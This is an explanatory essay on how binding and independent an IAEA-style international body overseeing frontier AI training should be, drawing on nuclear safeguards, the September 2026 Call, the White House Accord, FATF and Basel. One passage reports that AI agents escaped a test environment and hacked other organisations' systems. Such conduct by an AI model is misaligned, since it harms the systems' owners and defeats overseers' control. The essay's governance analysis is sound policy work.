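# How binding and independent an international body for frontier AI should be

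## What an IAEA-style body for frontier AI would oversee

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few private companies, mostly in the United States and China, do that work. Company executives, scientists and, since September 2026, a group of governments have proposed an international body to oversee it. The precedent they most often name is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons.

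In most proposals, an IAEA-style body for frontier AI would oversee training runs. What it has to oversee determines whether it would need the power to issue legally binding rules or only to publish advice, and whether it would need to act on its own judgement or could seek its members' consent at every step.

### Training runs and computing power

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or more adjustable numbers called parameters. To set these parameters, the developer trains the network by feeding it text, comparing its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this over trillions of words, and in later stages rewards the model for completing tasks correctly. Training compute is the total number of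 arithmetic operations in this process, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

There are two ways to estimate that total. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out the correction. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text would need about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. (The formula covers the main text-prediction stage and leaves out the later ones.)

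The other estimate is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the time they run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 50,000 of them would finish the job above in about ten weeks. With their servers and cooling, they would draw about 70 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. These are round numbers for illustration, and the newest clusters are larger.

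An overseer can use the second estimate without seeing the model, because chips, buildings, power lines and months of running time are hard to hide, and very few companies can make the chips. A regulator can also learn of a large run before the model exists, since the developer has to plan it in advance, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it has been trained and tested. This is why many proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act already contains one, at 10^25 FLOP.

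Compute, however, is only a proxy for capability, which is what people worry about. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with fewer operations. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question. A body that counted only training compute would miss some of these gains, and would miss more as methods improved.

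### The IAEA in outline

The IAEA grew out of US President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. He proposed that states should get access to nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons. The agency was founded in 1957. It writes safety standards for nuclear activities, inspects nuclear material and facilities, and helps states use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes such as power and medicine.

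Three organs run the IAEA. All member states sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year. A Board of Governors made up of 35 member states supervises the agency's work between those meetings. The Secretariat, led by a Director General, is the permanent staff, including the inspectors.

The inspectors' rights come from several legal agreements, which discussions of an "IAEA for AI" often conflate. The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, authorises it to carry out inspections, but a state does not open its facilities to inspectors just by joining. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is a separate treaty among states, and the IAEA is not a party to it. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection. Each then concludes a safeguards agreement with the agency, which sets out what the state declares and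 what inspectors may check. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA but never joined the NPT, so inspectors there see only the facilities those governments have agreed to submit.

An AI body would need similar layers of law. A founding statute alone would not give inspectors access to data centres, so states would also have to promise to accept inspections and then agree on their terms. Because companies own most data centres, national law would have to require them to admit inspectors.

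The IAEA's safeguards agreements bind the states that sign them, while its safety standards are mostly advice that governments may adopt or ignore.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw explicitly on the nuclear field. The comparison is at least as common outside universities. A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which Minval published in Russian, lists Elon Musk, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and CIA director John Ratcliffe among those who have made it. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, according to the essay, often points to the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI. The essay itself argues that nuclear history can be an inspiration but not a template.

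The comparison works best for the physical inputs, which inspectors can count in both cases. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large, specialised plants can produce. A frontier model needs tens of thousands of specialised chips in one or a few large sites. IAEA inspectors take a facility's starting stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure. Their benchmark is 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a state to make a bomb. An AI inspectorate could similarly multiply the number of chips at a site by their speed and running hours to find the most compute the site could have produced. The jobs its operator declares should account for most of that total.

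Even here the comparison is loose. Chips used to train a frontier model can be used the next day to answer customers' questions, so finding them in a building proves little about their use. The comparison breaks down once training ends, because a finished model is a file. People can copy, transfer and adapt it, whereas uranium stays where somebody puts it, as Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model*, a Romanian account of the same essay, points out. Companies also release models to the public on purpose. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog" to such a release in nuclear weapons. An IAEA-style body could therefore monitor how models are made well, but would have difficulty tracking where they go afterwards.

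The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that states designed and built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas frontier AI is built by private companies that are under strong commercial pressure and move faster than governments can regulate. The states that sign a treaty would therefore usually not be the ones developing the AI it covers. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear policy, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than creating international frameworks, and should come first. But the two tasks are hard to separate, because international inspectors could hardly enter a company's premises without a domestic law allowing it.

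Speed is also a problem. Seventeen years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the NPT's entry into force, and AI developers would release many generations of models in that time. Nuclear technology also has a limited set of uses, while AI is spreading into nearly every industry. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* bases its case mainly on this difference, arguing that a general-purpose technology is so fundamentally unlike nuclear technology that the analogy is a conceptually flawed basis for policy. This objection is strong against a body that would regulate AI as a whole, but weaker against one confined to the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford.

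There is also the question of how well the nuclear order itself has worked. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade; today nine do. Many people credit the NPT and the IAEA. The *Foreign Affairs* essay gives much of the credit to other causes:

- South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under heavy American pressure, sweetened with security guarantees and market access.
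- Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes.
- Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil after they became democracies.
- India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to have the bomb and got it.

This is good evidence that inspections were not enough by themselves, but weaker evidence that they contributed little. Pressure works only if somebody knows what a state is building, and inspectorates exist to find that out, even if national intelligence services often found out first. For an AI agency, formal powers may matter less than whether the strongest states support it.

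### The September 2026 Call

The most prominent recent request for such a body came on 21 September 2026, when Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finland's President Alexander Stubb launched a joint appeal at the United Nations in New York. The appeal followed a run of incidents, which The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* recounts. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a large repository of AI software, and Anthropic and Meta reported that some of their models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A News reported that Støre compared the institution he had in mind to the IAEA.

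*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the President of the Republic of Finland, is about a page long and contains three demands.

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
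3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed at the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, and the President of the European Commission. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent the following day. Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*, and Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila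 na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) put the total at about 30 by early November. The United States and China had still not signed in late October, and without them the signatories cannot oversee most frontier training, whatever powers they give the body.

Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). The Independent Singapore wrote that Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong took from it the modest idea that interested countries could start with a pilot programme for sharing reports of AI incidents and near misses, much as international aviation does.

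The Call leaves almost every design question open. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, it is not binding, creates no agency, defines no thresholds and sets up no global testing regime. Its wording is looser than some of the coverage suggested. Stanciuc wrote of a body to "verify compliance", and cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* wrote of binding standards. The signatories wrote only "enable verification", which could mean sending inspectors or just publishing test methods, and they did not describe the institution's standards as binding. The word "mandatory" appears in a request to companies, but the signatories did not say who would compel them. The thresholds the Call refers to concern capability, which somebody would have to test, and the text does not mention compute. The signatories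 also did not settle who would sit on the institution's board, who would pay for it, or what would follow a breach.

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while AI companies carried on, according to cash.ch. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws.

### Legal force and independence

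People who ask for a body "with teeth" usually want it to have both legal force and independence. Legal force is how far a rule binds under international law, which lawyers judge by the obligation it creates, how precise it is and how much power it delegates to a third party. Independence is how far a body can decide, spend and report without the approval of its members or of those it oversees. Existing arrangements include every combination of the two.

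The European Central Bank has both binding powers and independence. It has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014. It can send in inspectors, fine a bank or withdraw its licence, and the EU treaties forbid its officials to take instructions from any government. Its members had already agreed to share a currency before they gave it these supervisory powers, which suggests that creating such a body requires close prior cooperation between governments.

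The Biological Weapons Convention, which has outlawed biological weapons since 1975, is binding, but its administration and enforcement depend almost entirely on its member states. It has no inspectors, only a support unit with a handful of staff, and member states must keep renewing the unit's mandate. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

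The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by contrast, is largely independent, but no state has to act on its findings. The General Assembly created it in 2025 as a group of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI. No government edits their findings. The panel has published its first thematic brief, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed on the day of the Call, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Its independence is limited because the General Assembly appoints the members, and for only three years at a time.

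The accord that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House in September 2026 provides neither binding rules nor independent oversight. The companies committed to voluntary safety measures, and CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. An appeal that governments and seven companies backed in Paris on 9 November looks similar so far. The French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

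The designers of a body for frontier AI can move it between these positions by adjusting four things. One is the precision of its mandate. According to CNA, the roughly 400 scientists who called for an international body in October 2026 wanted it to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities and keep a registry of security incidents. That mandate is much narrower than "set standards", so a state or company would find it harder to claim that it had misunderstood its duties. But narrow wording also limits what the body can do when the technology changes.

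Member oversight covers who sits on the governing board, who appoints the chief, and which decisions the staff can take without a vote. Financial control depends on where the money comes from. Assessed contributions, which members owe under a fixed scale, are more secure than voluntary gifts, because a donor can attach conditions or stop paying. An AI body would face a further difficulty, because it might need the companies' own computers and staff to test their models.

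The last is permanence. A treaty with no end date binds its parties until they withdraw, and the body's staff can plan investigations that continue after the governments that object to them have left office. If the mandate expires every few years, members can rewrite outdated rules more easily, but any member that must consent to the renewal can ask for concessions in return.

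## What makes an international rule binding

*The Concept of Legalization* (2000) set out the usual scheme for comparing how binding international rules are. The article, by the political scientists and lawyers Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Duncan Snidal, rates rules on separate scales for obligation, precision and delegation. A rule can score high on one and low on the others.

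### Obligation, precision and delegation

Obligation means that a state has agreed to let others judge its conduct under international law. If it breaks the rule, other states can demand that it stop and repair the damage, and it cannot defend itself by saying that its policy has changed. Unconditional treaty duties are the most binding, followed by duties with reservations or escape clauses, and then recommendations. The least binding are texts in which governments expressly deny any intent to be legally bound, such as the 1992 forest principles, which were labelled "non-legally binding" in their title.

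Precision is how exactly a rule describes the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. "Declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP 30 days before it starts" leaves little to dispute, except perhaps how to count the operations. "Develop AI responsibly" is so vague that nobody could tell whether a company had complied.

Delegation means handing power to a third party, and Abbott and his co-authors measure it on two scales. The scale for settling disputes runs from bargaining between governments, through mediation and arbitration, to courts with binding judgments. The scale for making and carrying out rules runs from a forum for talks to a body that issues binding regulations and enforces them. Delegation is related to independence but distinct from it, since states can hand inspections to a body and still keep a vote over each one.

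The scales vary independently because each places a different burden on governments. Obligation exposes a state to legal claims, precision takes away its room for interpretation, and delegation takes away control. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and set numerical limits on missile launchers, but neither side would let a court settle their disputes. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was also binding, but it required little more than "appropriate measures". Governments added numerical limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol.

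Singapore has proposed something like the Vienna model for AI. Five days after the September 2026 Call, its foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan suggested a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* A framework convention normally creates a legal obligation early and leaves the detail to later agreements. This helps when states agree that there is a problem but not on what to do about it, though the risk is that they never reach those later agreements.

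Rules that score high on all three scales are hard law. Other written commitments are soft law, whether because they are not legally binding or because they are too vague to enforce.

### Is legality a matter of degree?

Kal Raustiala, an American law professor, thinks this mixes up different things. In *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), he argues that states choose between contracts, which are legally binding, and pledges, which are not, with nothing in between. He treats the depth of an agreement's demands and its system for monitoring and punishment as separate matters. This makes it easier to see how states trade one against another. For example, a government that accepts a binding agreement may protect itself by promising less or by weakening the monitoring.

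Whether an agreement is legally binding has important consequences. Breach of a treaty gives the other parties legal remedies, including in some cases the right to suspend their own duties. A treaty may also need a parliament's approval, which a pledge usually does not. Courts also have to answer yes or no when asked whether a document is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice considered minutes that the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain had signed after a meeting. Bahrain's minister insisted that he had never meant to conclude an agreement, but the judges found commitments in the text and held that it was binding.

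Raustiala is right about remedies, and negotiators who believe that a very detailed pledge is partly binding are mistaken. But he classes both the ozone convention and an agreement that lets inspectors into nuclear plants as simply binding. Someone designing an AI body needs to know whether a rule is legally binding, and then needs the scales to see how much it demands and who can check compliance.

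### The verbs of the White House Accord

President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page document sets out four layers of safety checks: internal controls on models during training and use, a company team that tests those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports.

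The document recommends these layers, although Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reported that it "mandates" them. Their firm verbs ("implement", "empower", "partner", "designate") all depend on an opening clause, "we believe each company should". In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US government committee that screens foreign investment, argues that a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from an agreement with a company. The first reports an opinion and the second recommends conduct, so nobody could prove a violation. "Will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so on this reading they committed only to holding meetings.

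That is slightly too strict, because the signatories also wrote that each company is "committed to doing this", which is more than an opinion. But they prefaced this with "regardless of whether this is required of companies", and added that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. They evidently knew they were not creating a legal duty. A consumer regulator might conceivably treat a broken public promise as deception, but the claim would fall under existing consumer law, not the Accord.

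The US government can make binding agreements with companies when a statute gives it the power. By law, the agreements that CFIUS negotiates to reduce security risks must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. No such statute backs the Accord.

The choice of verb matters just as much between states. Treaty drafters use "shall" for a duty. British officials write "will" in documents that they do not want to be binding, so even the Accord's strongest verb would not settle whether a text binds governments. In 2015 the Paris climate agreement was held up because the final draft used "shall" in a sentence on developed countries taking the lead with economy-wide emission targets. The American delegation insisted on "should", since a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent, and the organisers changed the word shortly before adoption. The agreement is still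 a treaty, so a binding treaty can include sentences that impose no obligation. When governments want no obligation at all, they write as the companies did. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, a US-led statement on supply chains for AI, opens with "affirm", "recognize" and "believe".

The Accord has since become more precise but no more binding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the administration and the companies set some dates on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. Each "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027. Journalists can now check whether a company has missed a date, but missing one is not illegal.

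### Five texts compared

The table scores the Accord and four other texts on the three scales. The scores are judgements of what each text does about the activity it covers.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Very low: voluntary | Low, but rising as dates are set | Very low: companies choose their own auditors |
| September 2026 Call | Very low: an appeal | Low | None |
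| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | High in form, probably low for frontier training | Probably low for frontier training | Probably low for frontier training |
| Comprehensive nuclear safeguards agreement | High: a treaty | High | High for inspection, lower for enforcement |
| FATF recommendations | Low: not legally binding | High | Medium: peer reviews and public lists |

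The Accord's precision is low because its main terms are undefined. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, pointed out in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the signatories defined neither "alignment" nor "robust internal controls" and proposed no way to measure them. Delegation is also low, although the Accord provides for outside auditors. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the text sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors and does not require companies to publish the results. No federal agency supervises compliance. A company could therefore choose and pay its own auditor and withhold a bad report.

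The Call scores low on every measure because its signatories asked others to act without binding themselves. Even a perfectly precise appeal would not increase the obligation.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. An agreement that founds an intergovernmental organisation is normally a treaty, so it binds the states that join, but it mostly covers membership, voting and money. China presented the organisation as a place to cooperate on development, align standards and help poorer countries benefit from AI. Those aims do not require strict rules on training runs, which is why its scores for such rules in the table are low. The scores would be higher if members had to declare training runs or admit inspectors.

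A comprehensive safeguards agreement is the nearest to hard law of the five. A state undertakes to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the text tells it what to do in detail. It must report changes in its stocks within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened. There is even a formula for how much routine inspection it has to put up with. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, other than a reactor or a sealed store, the yearly maximum is

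inspection days = 30 × √E

where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms" (for plutonium, simply its weight). One inspector working for one day counts as one inspection day. A plant with 400 kilograms of plutonium would thus face at most 600 inspection days a year. The ceiling never falls below 450, however small the plant. Because of the square root, a plant four times as large gets only twice the inspection. The parties settled in advance an argument that operators and inspectors would otherwise have had every year.

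IAEA staff check compliance, and an arbitral tribunal can settle most disputes about what the agreement means. Enforcement is weaker, because the agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council but cannot force it to comply.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has almost the opposite scores to the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its 40 recommendations create no treaty duty, but they are precise enough to specify that banks should keep records for at least five years. The Accord also uses the verb "should", but the companies behind it have no assessor, whereas FATF assessors judge compliance under a glossary that gives "should" the same meaning as "must".

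### From a treaty to a data centre

A treaty binds the states that join it. As companies, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot join one and generally cannot break one. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) gives the example of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It has 193 member states and a legally binding inspection system, but it cannot compel a private company in San Francisco to hand over its tests of whether a model can help make chemical weapons.

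In exceptional cases, an international body can bind companies directly. The European Central Bank can supervise banks because EU states have given the EU some of their lawmaking power. The International Seabed Authority signs contracts with mining companies to explore the deep ocean floor, though each company also needs a state to sponsor it. An AI body could use similar contracts if it had something to offer in return, such as access to chips. Otherwise, it would have to reach companies through national law.

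Suppose a treaty contains this rule: "Each party shall require every developer in its jurisdiction to declare, 30 days in advance, any training run above 10^26 FLOP." The wording is binding and fairly precise, but much more has to happen before a developer files a declaration.

A treaty creates no duties for a government that stays out, so a rule on frontier AI needs the states where developers are based to join. In the United States, a president who signs a treaty generally needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify it. The current administration does not want to sign one. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that its chief science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called there for "the rejection of global governance" in favour of national sovereignty over AI. If the administration keeps to this position,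 the United States will have no treaty duties to write into domestic law, and the rule will not bind the many frontier developers based there.

Next, each party needs a law that turns its promise into a duty for companies. In Britain a treaty does not bind companies until Parliament legislates, and American courts apply many treaties only after Congress has done the same. This can take years even when nobody opposes the treaty outright. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and its first declarations were due about a month later. Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, the Commerce Department issued the regulations at the end of 1999, and American chemical companies submitted their declarations in 2000. In three years an AI developer might release several generations of models. Under international law, a slow legislature is no excuse, so the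 state would be in breach throughout, but the companies would not.

The United States has had a rule much like this one. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, using an older law on defence production. Donald Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025. A statute would have been harder to remove, because Congress would have had to repeal it. By August 2026 the federal review of frontier models was voluntary and the government had not published its rulebook, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

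The EU's AI Act legally requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the training threshold of 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will reach it. But the Act mainly concerns models offered on the European market, so a company could train a model elsewhere for its own use without telling the Commission.

A government with the legal power can make a company act quickly. In June 2026, according to Biometric Update, a US directive required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. No international body has nearly that much power over an AI company. The directive was also clumsy, which suggests that a declaration law would need to fit what operators can find out.

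This matters most at the data centre, because the developer and the operator are often different companies. The developer knows what it plans to train. The operator knows how many chips it has rented out, how long they ran and how much power they drew, but it may not know whether a customer used them for training or for answering questions. If a statute covers only developers, the authorities have nothing to check a declaration against, and if it covers only operators, they get records of chip use that nobody can match to a model.

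A developer could also split a run between countries. The earlier example of 50,000 H100 chips running for ten weeks comes to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If half the chips were in one country and half in another, each operator would see only 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold. The law therefore has to count all the compute that goes into one model, wherever it is, and the two national authorities have to exchange records and employ staff who understand them. If one country has not joined the treaty, the other will probably never see the full total.

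The company would normally send the declaration to its own government, which would pass the information on to the international body. The body would deal only with the government. If the company lies, it breaks national law, and its government answers internationally for failing to pass or enforce that law.

### How non-binding rules acquire force

The FATF has had a large influence on national law without going through this process. Assessors from other countries visit a member for about two weeks and grade its laws against each of the 40 recommendations. They also grade eleven outcomes, such as whether the authorities seize criminals' money. The FATF then publishes their report. A country with poor results usually gets a year to improve, and if it does not, the members can put it on a public "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. The worst cases go on a "black list", and the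 FATF asks governments to take protective measures against those countries.

Banks do much of the enforcing. When a country is grey-listed, they see customers there as risky, so they ask more questions, charge more or leave. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that a listing reduces money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. The exact figure is uncertain because listed countries often have other troubles that deter investors. Julia Morse reached a compatible result in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than others did, and attributed this largely to pressure from markets.

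The method works less well on powerful countries. In 2016 FATF assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for preventing people from hiding who owns a company. The United States passed a law against this in January 2021, and companies had to start reporting their owners in 2024, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies. The FATF has never put the United States on its grey list. This should worry anyone who hopes to copy the FATF for AI, because so many frontier developers are American.

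The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has no legal authority. In 1988 it agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Under the original weights, a company loan counted in full, a home mortgage counted at half its value and a rich country's government bond did not count. A bank with $100 billion of each had weighted assets of $150 billion and needed $12 billion of capital. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard in some form.

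The standard spread partly because supervisors could write it into their own rules for the banks they already controlled. There was also some pressure from American and British regulators, who had agreed on a common standard between themselves in 1987. Foreign banks had reason to fear that they would have to meet it in New York and London. American banks wanted their Japanese rivals to face the same requirements. The standard still depends on national consent, however, and both the United States and Britain missed the January 2023 start date for its latest revision.

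AI meets some of the same conditions. Training compute is about as easy to count as bank capital, and AI companies have a reason to want common rules, as banks did. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Sofi.

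Companies cannot easily fix this among themselves, though. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that US antitrust law could treat a joint decision to slow development as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Banks did not have this problem with the Basel standard, because public supervisors wrote it. Standards for testing AI models probably carry less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow down, but companies would still be safer with a government involved.

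The main thing AI standards lack is a domestic supervisor. By 1988 every major financial centre had an authority that could examine a bank's books and punish it. California and the EU now require frontier developers to publish how they manage risk, and New York will follow in 2027, but these requirements don't amount to bank-style supervision. There is also no agreed measure of whether a model is safe, so an assessor could evaluate a company's paperwork more easily than its models.

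AI standards would also need something like the banks' fear of losing access to New York and London. Losing access to advanced chips is the obvious candidate, and the United States has great influence over who can buy them. It could use this influence to enforce a declaration rule in much of the world without a treaty. Other governments have no equally strong means of enforcing the rule in the United States. The EU comes closest because American companies want to sell there, but they can keep a model off the European market and go on training it.

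## What binding rules achieve and which states accept them

Governments can change one another's laws without a treaty, as the FATF and the Basel Committee have shown, so anyone proposing a treaty on frontier AI has to explain what the legal form would add. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who helped develop the scales of obligation, precision and delegation, argue in "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000; reprinted in Ku and Diehl, *International Law*, 2009) that neither hard nor soft law is better in general. They think governments tend to want hard law when they have to rely on one another's promises, and soft law when a treaty would be too burdensome or when they do not yet know what to put in it.

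### The case for hard law and the case for soft law

Suppose two governments both want to limit risky training runs, but each fears that the other will continue in secret. Neither will restrict its own companies in exchange for a promise that the other can break without consequence. A treaty makes the promise more credible because breaking it has worse consequences. Precise wording leaves fewer excuses, and if an outside body interprets the text, a government cannot simply declare itself compliant.

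Once a treaty's duties are part of national law, domestic courts, regulators and rival ministries can use them against a government that changes its mind. A treaty can also help protect a government from legal claims by companies. The tobacco company Philip Morris took Uruguay to international arbitration in 2010 over its rules for cigarette packets, and lost in 2016. Uruguay had cited the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes as crucial to its defence. A government facing a similar claim from an AI developer could cite an AI treaty in the same way.

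Reputation also discourages breaches, since a government that breaks one treaty will find others warier of signing the next. But a government can weaken this deterrent by presenting a breach as a special case. In the 19th century, the United States often broke its treaties with Native American nations while insisting that its agreements with European states were a different matter.

Soft law is usually faster to agree on than a binding treaty. In 2023 the G7 countries took about five months to agree on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Diplomats spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took another four years to enter into force. Soft law is also easier to revise as governments learn more. Nobody knows whether 10^26 FLOP will still be a sensible threshold in three years, and a government that fears being stuck with a bad number may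 refuse to sign a binding treaty or demand escape clauses.

States also face what Abbott and Snidal call the cost to sovereignty, which is the control a state gives up whenever outsiders can judge or decide what it used to settle for itself. This loss is large for frontier AI because inspectors in a data centre might come across military work or trade secrets. Soft law keeps the loss small, and governments that want different things can sign the same text and carry it out in their own way.

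States can also sign a voluntary agreement and do nothing. In 2010 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code to discourage rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses from poor countries that were short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment of health personnel* followed four high-income countries. Eleven months after adoption, and again after four years, most of the people the researchers consulted said the code had not significantly changed policy or regulation. The code had no equivalent of the FATF's public lists to make governments pay attention.

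### What studies of treaties have found

Treaties do not have a strong record either. The broadest test so far is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). In an account for Democracy Without Borders, Steven Hoffman said that over ten years his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effect of a treaty. The team then statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies. They concluded that most treaties had failed to produce the effects governments intended, and that only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced them.

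The team also looked for features that negotiators could include to make treaties more effective. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security, only enforcement mechanisms appeared to have that potential. An AI treaty without them would therefore belong to the category with the weakest record.

They also found that successful treaties seemed to work more through socialisation, meaning that governments came to see certain conduct as normal, than through long-term legal processes. If so, a respected voluntary standard might achieve part of the same effect, which would weaken the case for hard law.

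These results call for caution because researchers cannot assign treaties to countries at random, and the states that join a treaty differ from those that stay out. Governments also accept enforcement most readily where they have a lot to gain from each other, as in trade, so some of the apparent effect of enforcement may come from that shared interest. An average across human rights, fisheries and tariffs is also a poor guide to a single agreement between nuclear-armed rivals. Even with these limits, the review puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a treaty without enforcement to change what states do.

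### Do states keep only easy promises?

Many international lawyers are more optimistic because states seem to keep most of their treaty promises. Chayes and Chayes (1993) gave the best-known defence of this view in *On Compliance*, although they began by denying that anyone could measure the overall rate of compliance. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and no one can sensibly express that record as a percentage.

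Chayes and Chayes assumed that states generally tend to comply with treaties. Officials do not have time to reconsider whether each treaty is still worth following, so they follow the rule unless something has clearly changed. They have also usually shaped the rule to suit their country. Before the talks on the ozone convention, for example, nine departments and other official bodies had to clear the US State Department's draft position. Chayes and Chayes argued that states often fall short without deliberately deciding to cheat, for instance because the text is unclear or the government lacks the money or staff to carry it out. On this view, an AI body should mostly clarify rules, offer help and make conduct visible, and punishment matters much less.

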